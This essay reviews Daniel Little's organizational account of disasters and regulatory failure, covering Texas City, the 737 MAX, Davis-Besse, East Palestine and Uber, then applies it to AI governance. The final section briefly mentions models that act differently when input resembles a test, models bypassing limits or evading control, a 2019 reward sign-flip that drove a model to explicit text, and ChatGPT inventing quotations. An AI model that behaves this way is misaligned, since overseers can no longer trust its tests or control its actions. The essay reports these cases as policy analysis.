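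With hindsight, investigators can pick out the one warning that mattered from hundreds that did not. They also tend to find the kind of cause they look for. The CSB modelled its inquiry on the investigation into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had strongly emphasized organizational causes.

This objection applies less to Texas City than to most cases, because many of the criticisms date from before the explosion. In 2004 an industry benchmark ranked the refinery 79th of 82 in the country for keeping its equipment available, and by August of that year it accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents. However, an independent panel later found serious process safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries, and only Texas City had suffered a disaster on this scale, so apparently a refinery can have such problems for years without one.

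The natural way to check whether flaws like NASA's are enough to cause disasters is to study an organization that works. Vaughan studied American air traffic control, observing controllers at four facilities in the Boston area. She told Columbia News in *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* that she began by asking, "What makes this system so safe, or is it?" The system had many of NASA's problems. Congress had underfunded it for decades, its equipment was old, it was short of staff, and everyone worked to a schedule. If those problems were enough to cause disasters, planes would collide much more often than they do.

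Vaughan attributes the difference largely to controllers' ability to act on problems. They work close together, argue openly and adapt standard procedures to local conditions. They have a union and, since the 1990s, a legal right to a say in new technology. In 2004 the Federal Aviation Administration moved two radar teams, from Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, into one large new control room. The controllers could no longer hear one another, supervisors could not reach them quickly, and the Manchester staff struggled to learn Boston's more complicated airspace. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the room, redivided the airspace and tied pay to each controller's skill level. The merged centre became a model for others. At NASA, by contrast, 17 years after Challenger, engineers asked for photographs of the damage to Columbia and did not get them.

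In *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023), Little reviews Vaughan's book on air traffic control. He accepts her finding that safety depends on skills that controllers acquire through long practice and could not fully write down. He also endorses her warning that cutting staff to remove "waste" makes collisions slightly more likely. Her work adds a reason why one underfunded organization fails and another copes, which the disaster cases cannot provide. It also shifts attention from managers' incentives to the power of the people who do the work.

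Two organizations are a small sample, and these two also differ in ways unrelated to how they treat their staff. Shuttles were experimental and flew rarely, while controllers handle standardized airliners all day and so find out quickly when something does not work. NASA's engineers might therefore have done no better if they had belonged to a union and worked in a smaller room.

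## How regulators fail to stop them

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether new airliners are safe enough to carry passengers. In March 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two flights.

Little thinks dangerous industries need regulators because companies can often leave other people to suffer the harm from a hazard. In *Regulatory failure* (2018), he writes that markets alone will therefore produce too little safety. But he thinks regulators have their own weaknesses, which let hazards through in different ways.

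### How a hazard gets past a regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public, which can happen without bribery. An expensive safety rule has a few opponents who will pay for lobbyists, while the many people it would protect are mostly occupied with other things. Little adds in a December 2019 post on Understanding Society that the public seldom stays interested in a hazard for long, or cares much about one in another part of the country. As a result, the agency never writes the rule, or writes it and grants exceptions.

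An agency short of money and experts has to trust a company's calculations because it cannot check them. Even an agency that understands a hazard may lack the power to do anything about it. Little's example is the Chemical Safety Board, which can investigate an explosion and recommend changes but cannot order them or fine anyone.

Staff also move between agencies and industry. In an example Little takes from the New York Times, Ali Bahrami led the FAA office that oversaw airliners, then joined a trade group whose members include Boeing. There he urged the FAA to let manufacturers do as much certification work as possible. He later returned to the FAA as its top safety official. The danger is that officials come to share the industry's opinion about which checks are unnecessary. Such a career isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and officials have to learn about airliners somewhere.

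Finally, legislators who dislike regulation can cut the budget of an agency that enforces its rules, which gives its officials a reason to be lenient.

These failures need different remedies, even though they look alike from outside because the agency allowed something dangerous in each case. More money would help an agency that can't check a company's work, but a captured agency might spend it on approving things faster.

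### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX was a new version of a plane that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. Each plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally, and could do it again after the pilots corrected it.

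This happened on both flights, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight in Indonesia and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The pilots could have stopped it by cutting power to the tail surface with two switches, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. A crew had cut the power on the same Lion Air plane the day before, on the advice of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The captain did not report this in the maintenance log.

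Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. They wanted airline pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 they rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because it might have required that training. The same year, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

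The FAA relied on delegated regulation, in which the regulator leaves much of the technical safety assessment to the regulated company's own staff. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives checked designs on the FAA's behalf. Little reported on Understanding Society in August 2019 that the FAA delegated 96% of certification work to the manufacturer.

That figure would matter less if the FAA had kept the most dangerous 4% for itself. But Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny, and Boeing employees evaluated the system themselves. According to Loyola University Chicago's *Regulatory Shortcuts Taken in Creation of 737 Max Jets*, only two FAA employees took part in the technical review that followed, and neither had mastered the system. Writers at Seattle University object less to delegation itself than to the FAA letting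 Boeing influence what was delegated.

### What the investigators found

Little published *Regulatory failure and the 737 MAX disasters* (2019) 17 days after the second crash. He blamed pressure to save time and money, and an FAA that relied on engineers whose careers depended on Boeing. In May, in *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* (2019), he added that Boeing had disempowered its engineers, that the FAA lacked the expertise to detect design failures, and that Boeing had too much influence over regulators and legislators. He called this analysis preliminary.

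The House committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months investigating, received about 600,000 pages of records, and confirmed most of what he had written. Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorized representatives supports his point about conflicting interests. Of those who responded, 39% had felt "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Some of Little's details were wrong or incomplete. He repeated an early suspicion that the pilots had about 40 seconds to regain control, but the flights lasted 13 and six minutes, and the pilots fought MCAS repeatedly. A 2012 Boeing simulator test provides a more useful number. One of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic, while federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required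 it to.

Little's point about expertise also needs correcting, because hiring more engineers would not have solved one of the FAA's problems. Its managers sometimes sided with Boeing when their own engineers considered a design feature unsafe, as they did over lightning protection on the 787.

The FAA's engineers had little chance to object to MCAS. In March 2016 two Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. They also found poor communication among the FAA's own offices, the same loose coupling that Little describes in companies.

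The investigators also reported that one authorized representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which contributed to the crashes, but did not tell the FAA. Some such failures to inform the FAA did not break its rules.

The committee's staff called all this regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The cases where managers overruled their own engineers are good evidence of capture. The failure to catch MCAS is weaker evidence, because an honest agency that knew as little could have made the same mistake. Capture may still explain why the FAA was content to know so little.

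### Certification since the crashes

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. Manufacturers' employees could still act on the FAA's behalf, but Congress required the FAA to approve each of them and forbade companies to interfere with their work.

The FAA also took back the separate task of issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a particular plane matches the approved design. It stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts, and the FAA limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build each month. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. Going into 2026, the FAA was delegating more than it had just after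 the crashes, but under stricter rules than when it approved MCAS.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In the autumn of 2001, inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, were worried enough about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to prepare an emergency shutdown order. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, the agency's inspector general found that senior officials held off issuing it, partly to spare the plant's finances. When workers checked the reactor in February 2002, they found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in its steel vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant.

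An NRC task force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse, which Little uses as an example of regulatory failure, was preventable. EHS Today reported that the task force blamed the agency, the plant and the industry for failing to follow up on what they knew from experience. Most of the task force's 51 recommendations concerned enforcing existing requirements better, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53*. The findings therefore support Little, and they imply that stricter rules alone would not have helped much.

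In *Testing the NRC* (2019), Little suggests why the NRC is reluctant to enforce its rules. He quotes Perrow's account of how a magazine story embarrassed the agency into inspecting plants more strictly. Senator Pete Domenici, whose subcommittee controlled the NRC's budget, then commissioned a study and declared that the agency could manage with $90 million less and 700 fewer employees, and the stricter inspections soon ended.

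Little also relies on David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, who said the NRC is "as good a regulator as Congress permits it to be". Lochbaum's full opinion is more mixed. He told Gavett (2012), in *David Lochbaum*, that his biggest concern was the NRC's inconsistency, and he had found that the agency had intervened successfully in some critical situations.

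Little also argues, in *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), that the NRC hardly regulates how plants are managed, even though bad management causes accidents. The agency estimates risk by combining the failure rates of a plant's many parts, and it wanted to include a number for management. Researchers at Brookhaven Laboratory identified more than 20 promising organizational factors, but measuring them was expensive and intrusive, and the plants' owners objected. Researchers also struggled to show that the factors correlated with safety.

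Little thinks the NRC was wrong to demand numbers, since sociologists can learn a lot about an organization without them. I think he is right about sociology, but a regulator has a harder task. An official who orders a company to replace its managers needs evidence that will survive an appeal, and "the culture seemed poor" may not. Little is also slightly too bleak when he says that, after Davis-Besse, the NRC imposed organizational requirements on that plant but not on others. In 2006, it added safety culture to what inspectors consider at every plant.

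Little's posts on the NRC predate the changes of 2025. Geiger (2026) writes in *The transformation of the NRC* that the agency's membership, mandate and relationship to the executive branch changed more that year than in any comparable period in four decades. President Trump dismissed a commissioner that year and ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Little's worry about political pressure is, if anything, more relevant now.

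### Freight rail

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying vinyl chloride, a toxic and flammable chemical, derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. In *Regulatory failure in freight rail traffic* (2023), Little connects the accident to small crews, long trains and an industry that, according to the New York Times, had spent $454 million on lobbying over 20 years. State and local governments can do almost nothing, because Congress and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) hold the power to regulate railways.

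The NTSB (2025), the federal board that investigates transport accidents, gives a narrower official explanation. It says a wheel bearing overheated and trackside monitoring did not diagnose it in time to prevent the derailment. No federal rule required railways to install these heat detectors or set the temperature at which a train had to stop. That gap supports Little's general point about regulation better than the crew size does. He says the crew had only two people, but a trainee was also aboard.

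There is some evidence that cost cutting affected safety. A union official testified that railcar inspections had become rarer and less thorough because of staff cuts, time constraints and loopholes in the rules (Fortune, 2023), though the union has an interest in more staff. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the seven largest railways cut their staff by about 28% between 2011 and 2021 and ran longer trains, but FRA officials called the data on the effects inconclusive. ICLE, a think tank that opposes the safety bill Congress considered after the derailment, points out that rail remains one of the safest ways to move freight over land.

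The evidence that the industry blocks rules is stronger. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) traced reforms that accident investigators had recommended repeatedly, sometimes for decades. They found a cycle in which the industry objected, the FRA did nothing, Congress gave way and another accident followed. Three large railways did not dispute the findings. ProPublica found that federal regulators had responded slowly to warnings about long trains.

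### Perrow's complaint and the case for delegation

Little draws on Perrow's *Cracks in the "Regulatory State"* (2015) to interpret the MAX and the railways. Perrow argues that the American government has been retreating from regulation, contrary to political scientists who described recent decades as the rise of a "regulatory state". He says regulators now mostly advise, while firms largely police themselves and some choose their own inspectors. A chemical company might pick local firefighters as inspectors, who know how much the town depends on the company. Perrow writes that almost every major industrial accident in recent times involved regulatory failure or deregulation, and that he knows of no safety innovation that regulation has stifled.

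The claim about accidents has the same weakness as Little's claim about flawed organizations, because people looking back will nearly always find a regulatory failure too. Perrow knows of no innovations that regulation stifled, but that is weak evidence, because an invention that regulation prevented would be hard to find.

There is also a good case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know more about a new Boeing than anyone else, and the FAA would have to hire many more engineers to duplicate their work. Congress has encouraged delegation partly to avoid paying for that. Delegation also lets the FAA concentrate on the most critical questions and gets new planes into service sooner. Flying became much safer in the two decades before the MAX crashes, while the FAA was delegating heavily, so delegation can't be as dangerous as Perrow's argument implies. It seems to work when the company tells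 the regulator what it knows and the regulator decides for itself what to check.

### The safety case

In May 2023 Little briefly endorsed the safety case, an alternative that Andrew Hopkins favours. Under this system, the operator of a hazardous facility must give a regulator a documented argument that the facility is safe enough to run. Britain adopted the system for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

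The operator lists the major accidents that could happen at the facility and what could start them. It describes the equipment and procedures that would prevent each one or limit the damage, and argues that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth. The facility may run only if the regulator accepts the argument. Inspectors can later check whether the operator is doing what it promised.

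This still uses the company's expertise, but it leaves the judgement to someone the company does not employ. For MCAS, Boeing would have had to explain what would happen if the sensor failed. It would probably have answered that the pilots would respond in time. The outcome would then have depended largely on whether an FAA engineer asked for the simulator results.

The usual criticism of safety cases is that they can become mere paperwork. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. Nancy Leveson's related objection is that people told to argue that something is safe will look for evidence that it is.

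Like Hopkins's hazard reviews, a safety case misses hazards nobody has imagined. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) describes how independent firms in complex industries such as Norway's offshore oil can create hazards together without any of them knowing. A regulator also needs experts to tell a good safety case from a merely long one, so it still needs funding under this system.

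### What a legislature could change

Regulators are organizations too, and their staff have much the same troubles as company staff. In a draft internal survey that the House committee obtained, 49% of the FAA safety staff who responded believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues didn't report them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* reports that only 61% of NRC staff thought people could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.

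Little suggests that closer links among an agency's scientists, inspectors and commissioners might help. They might have helped with MCAS, because different FAA offices knew different things, but they would have done less at Davis-Besse, where senior officials knew about the inspectors' concerns and chose to wait.

The actor-centred view is more useful to a legislature when it concerns particular people, because a law against regulatory capture is hard to draft. If the engineers who sign off on the FAA's behalf depend on Boeing for their careers, Congress can protect them from their managers. It can also require them to report failed tests if they may now legally keep quiet about them. The 2020 law did some of this.

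Advice is much less useful when the trouble lies in the legislature. If senators threaten the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget because it inspects too strictly, advising the Senate to support strict inspection will not achieve much. Little looks to the press and public interest groups, which can keep paying attention after most people have stopped. Even so, the timing of reform seems to depend heavily on disasters. Congress tightened aircraft certification within two years of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. Nobody died in the East Palestine derailment, and the rail safety bill that followed failed in its first Congress and was reintroduced in the next. Since public attention won't last, legislators would do well to use it to pass duties and job protections that stay in force by default, rather than a bigger inspection budget, which needs defending every year.

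## What the view implies for governing AI

Little has written about AI several times, mostly about what the software can do and how people should use it. His writing on AI came closest to his work on disasters in August 2019, when he discussed an AI company and the law that governs it.

### What Little has written about AI

The last of the five failures Little found in one day's business news involved DeepMind, Google's AI company. Its researchers had built a system to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Little welcomed early diagnosis but worried that Google might end up controlling patients' records. On Understanding Society, he called this dysfunction "latent rather than explicit" and said personal medical data needed effective legislation. He doubted that even a $5 billion settlement would change how Facebook treated its users' data.

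Little conflated two projects. The kidney study used more than 700,000 anonymous records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Fortune (2019). The British records went into Streams, a DeepMind app for hospital staff, and VentureBeat reported that nobody had asked the more than 1.6 million patients for consent. In 2017, two years before Little wrote, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the hospital trust supplying those records had broken data protection law. That ruling makes the British case a better example of organizational failure than he realized. But the failure was careless handling of data, which is weak evidence about whether AI systems will do dangerous things.

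In *Responsible innovation and the philosophy of technology* (January 2020), Little discussed a European movement that wants the public to help decide which technologies companies develop. René von Schomberg, one of its leaders, thinks governments are wrong to consider only risk and safety. Little mostly defends the governments. He accepts compulsory rules against harm, and he thinks the public should have a say in research it pays for. Beyond that, he favours a presumption that inventors may use their talents as they like. He would urge companies to consider the public good, though he admits there is little evidence that such appeals work.

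On this principle, a government could forbid the release of an AI model because it was dangerous, but not because the public would prefer companies to work on something else. The principle is less clear on whether a government could stop a company from training a model that might turn out to be dangerous, because Little does not say how probable a harm must be before it outweighs the inventor's freedom. He also defends that freedom on the grounds of individual creativity and fulfilment, so a company with thousands of employees has a weaker claim to it than a person does.

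In a 2018 post, *Folk psychology and Alexa*, Little predicted that more capable successors to Alexa would have no minds, but that people would find it almost impossible not to treat them as if they did.

Little had thought the excitement about ChatGPT overblown, but an evening with it in early 2023 changed his mind, as he reported in *ChatGPT as an academic writer* (2023). Its answers amazed him, though he could not tell which to trust. In a conversation about the wartime massacre of Jews at Jedwabne in Poland, he asked for sources on Poland's libel and slander laws, and it cited three news articles that apparently did not exist. It was also so even-handed about the Holocaust that he found it a bit apologist. He did not want AI to make people's ethical judgements for them, but he still wanted history to include them. The next day, in *Ten paper topics in philosophy and history framed by ChatGPT*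 (2023), he estimated that a student could use it to do 10 to 20 hours' work on a paper in two hours.

He was much harsher by March, in *ChatGPT makes stuff up* (2023). ChatGPT had invented five quotations from his own book, including one from page 97 of a 68-page book. It had also made up reviews of another of his books and attributed them to real scholars. Little concluded that it only strings together words that tend to occur together, and that such programs are very far from general AI. This was good advice about citations in 2023, but it is a poor guide to current systems, which can search for sources and complete technical work that would take a skilled person days.

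In his ChatGPT posts, Little never discusses why OpenAI released a program that invented references or whether anyone there objected, though he would normally ask such questions about a refinery. Applying his account of disasters to AI developers is therefore an inference from his work, and he might not accept all of it.

### The Uber crash

One fatal accident allows a fairly direct test of Little's view. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

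The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But BTW Media reports that the board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's software limited how hard the car could brake, so the company relied on the operator to brake harder in an emergency. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off while the car drove itself. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, yet about five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, removing the colleague who might have noticed that the operator had stopped watching.

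The software was also at fault. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, so it never correctly identified Herzberg. Little's scheme can include this as a system failure alongside the organizational ones. The case fits his account about as well as Texas City does, although prosecutors charged the operator, not the company.

After the crash, the NTSB recommended that companies submit a safety plan before testing such cars on public roads, and that the federal road safety agency review each plan, as the trade magazine ISHN reported. This is close to the safety case Little favours.

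### Competition to release

Production pressure at an AI developer is mostly pressure to release a model before a competitor does. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was only one departing employee, and he had a grievance, but his job had let him see how the company treated safety work.

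AI developers' incentives differ from those of the refinery manager with a bonus. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers have each finished a model with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, and that three more months of testing would reduce that chance to 0.2%. An accident would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer responsible would have to pay $5 billion. The testing is worth $800 million to the world (0.8% of $100 billion) but only $40 million to the developer (0.8% of $5 billion).

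Suppose that waiting costs a developer $20 million if its competitor also waits, but $200 million if the competitor releases at once and takes its customers. Each developer does better by doing what it expects the other to do, so both could release early even though each would prefer that they both wait. If waiting cost each of them $60 million even when both waited, neither would wait unless forced to.

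The owners of a refinery can solve the bonus problem themselves by paying their manager differently, because they bear much of the cost of an explosion. The owners of an AI developer may want an early release as much as their managers do. Little's usual remedy is a safety officer who can stop a release, but that officer would then be stopping something the owners want. A rule that applies to every developer looks more promising, but companies can use agreements to slow down together for purposes other than safety.

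### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

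The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that builds powerful models has real secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle them like anyone else. But a company that wanted to get rid of critics would probably cite a confidentiality rule, since nearly everyone who works with an outside evaluator comes close to breaking one.

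For Little's purposes, though, what the remaining staff believe matters more than who is right. If they think a badly worded message to METR could get them fired, they will tell METR less, even if OpenAI dismissed their colleagues for proper reasons. Texas City's "culture of discipline" exempted genuine mistakes, but some staff were still afraid to report incidents. OpenAI could check for this problem with an anonymous survey like the one Boeing ran in 2016, preferably conducted by an outsider, and publish the results. It could also state in advance what its researchers may tell evaluators without asking permission.

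The case is evidence that information could be lost this way, but not that such a loss has caused an accident. It is also only one dispute at one company.

### Who should test the models

AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, which resembles the delegated regulation that failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. But developers have more freedom than Boeing had. The FAA wrote the standards that Boeing's employees applied, and it could take back the work it had delegated, as it later did in part. A developer working under its own safety policy chooses the tests, the standard a model must meet and what to do if the model fails.

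The case for delegation is also stronger, because the developer's staff know the model best and governments struggle to hire people with the same skills. As with the MAX, much depends on whether the company must report bad results and whether the regulator can decide for itself what to check.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require the leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing, and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

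Little's work most clearly supports the use of evaluators, because they could learn about failed tests that the company would not volunteer. But evaluators would not be enough by themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, as it does at other American reactors, and they did not prevent the failure there. Evaluators would also need protection from the companies they work in and a superior who acts on what they report.

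Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Little worries about nearly the reverse, since in his cases the industry weakens the rules or gets exemptions from them, as the railways did. Sacks's complaint makes more sense given an older argument from economics that established companies may welcome regulation because it costs their smaller competitors more. A large developer can afford a department that deals with evaluators, while a new one may not be able to.

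A company's request for a rule does not show that the rule serves the company. Amodei's plan covers only the most advanced developers, which spares most small companies, and the waiting period would apply first to whoever had the strongest model. But it could also protect the leaders from a challenger about to join them. Much would depend on details such as who sets the tests and whether the agency could refuse Anthropic itself. If the government's evaluators came mostly from the big laboratories and expected to return there, Sacks's charge and Little's worry would both apply.

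### Other organizational accounts of AI risk

Others have applied the study of accidents to AI more directly than Little has. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, devoted a chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* to organizational risks. They begin with the Challenger disaster, draw on Perrow's theory of normal accidents, and recommend internal auditors and a culture in which staff question whether a system is safe. They also point out that accidents happened with rockets and reactors, which engineers understood far better than anyone understands AI.

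One of their examples is a mistake at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers were training a language model on people's ratings of its text when a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so that the worst-rated text received the highest reward. Raters had been told to give very low marks to anything sexually explicit, and the model soon produced little else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished. They wrote that a cord like those on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker can pull to stop production, might have prevented the mistake. Little recommends the same for surgical teams.

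Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are less alarmed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to arrive gradually because organizations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think ordinary safety engineering and regulation of particular industries can handle most accidents. They think the market helps too, and point out that Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after the Tempe crash, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept growing.

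Little's cases suggest less confidence in the market. Customers can see that a car has killed someone, but they could not see the corrosion at Davis-Besse or the missing sensor check in MCAS, and they are unlikely to see a rare fault in a model. A company may well lose business after an accident, but that does little good if the accident is very large.

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly agree with Hendrycks and his colleagues that organizations matter, but they disagree about how dangerous AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by a model pursuing the wrong goals as the most speculative of the risks they consider, and they would put most safeguards where people use AI, such as hospitals and power grids. Hendrycks and his colleagues take that risk seriously and want much more caution from the companies that build the models. Little's view cannot settle this disagreement,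 because it explains why organizations mishandle hazards, not how large a particular hazard is.

### When nobody knows how to make it safe

In most of Little's cases, an organization fails to use knowledge that it or somebody else already has. People already knew how to prevent the explosion at Texas City, where BP could have repaired the gauge and built a flare. Boeing, likewise, could have made MCAS compare both sensors.

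Advanced AI may be different because nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A well-run laboratory with honest managers and no deadline could follow the best available methods and still release a model that does something terrible. The engineers who worked on Challenger's O-rings followed their rules carefully and were wrong. Better management would not have given them the knowledge they lacked, although it might have made them less certain.

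An AI model is also harder to check than a refinery. Nobody in an old refinery understands the whole plant, but engineers designed each part, and the plant works the same way during an inspection as on any other day. Developers train a neural network without designing its internal workings, and it can behave differently when its input resembles a test. This weakens a safety case that rests on test results, even if the developer prepares it conscientiously.

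Hopkins's approach to complexity offers a partial answer. Organizations can limit what a model can reach, monitor what it does and be ready to shut it down without predicting every way it could go wrong. But this works only if the model cannot bypass the limits, which is harder to guarantee as models become more capable.

Organizations still decide what to do when they don't know the risks. They choose whether to train a model, how much evidence of safety to require, and whether to release the model when the evidence is poor. NASA's managers made such a choice when they asked for clear proof of danger before they would delay a launch. A developer could require clear proof of safety instead, and accept that it might have to wait a long time.

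I think this answer is right, but it shows only that a good organization is necessary, as Little said in 2008 about technologies in general, not that improving organizations is the best use of the next dollar. At Texas City, most of the money should have gone to maintenance and staff. For AI, more of it should probably go to research on making models reliable, although a badly run company might ignore the results. And if it is prudent not to build something yet, one company's restraint will not achieve much while its competitors continue, so governments need to make that decision.

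AI also has very few disasters to study. Macrae notes in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* that researchers have done little systematic work on how social and organizational conditions make these systems fail. The Uber crash is a useful case, but a car that fails to recognize a pedestrian is very different from a model that evades its developers' control. For now, AI executives who took Little's advice to read case studies would have to read mainly about refineries, reactors and aircraft.

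Near-misses could supply some of the missing cases. The 2019 mistake at OpenAI harmed nobody, and outsiders can learn from it because the researchers published what happened, including that they were asleep. Companies have less reason to publish such mistakes now that they compete for customers and face lawsuits. Aviation has a similar problem, so pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and receive some protection from penalties. A legislature could set up a similar system for the staff of AI developers without first deciding how dangerous AI is.
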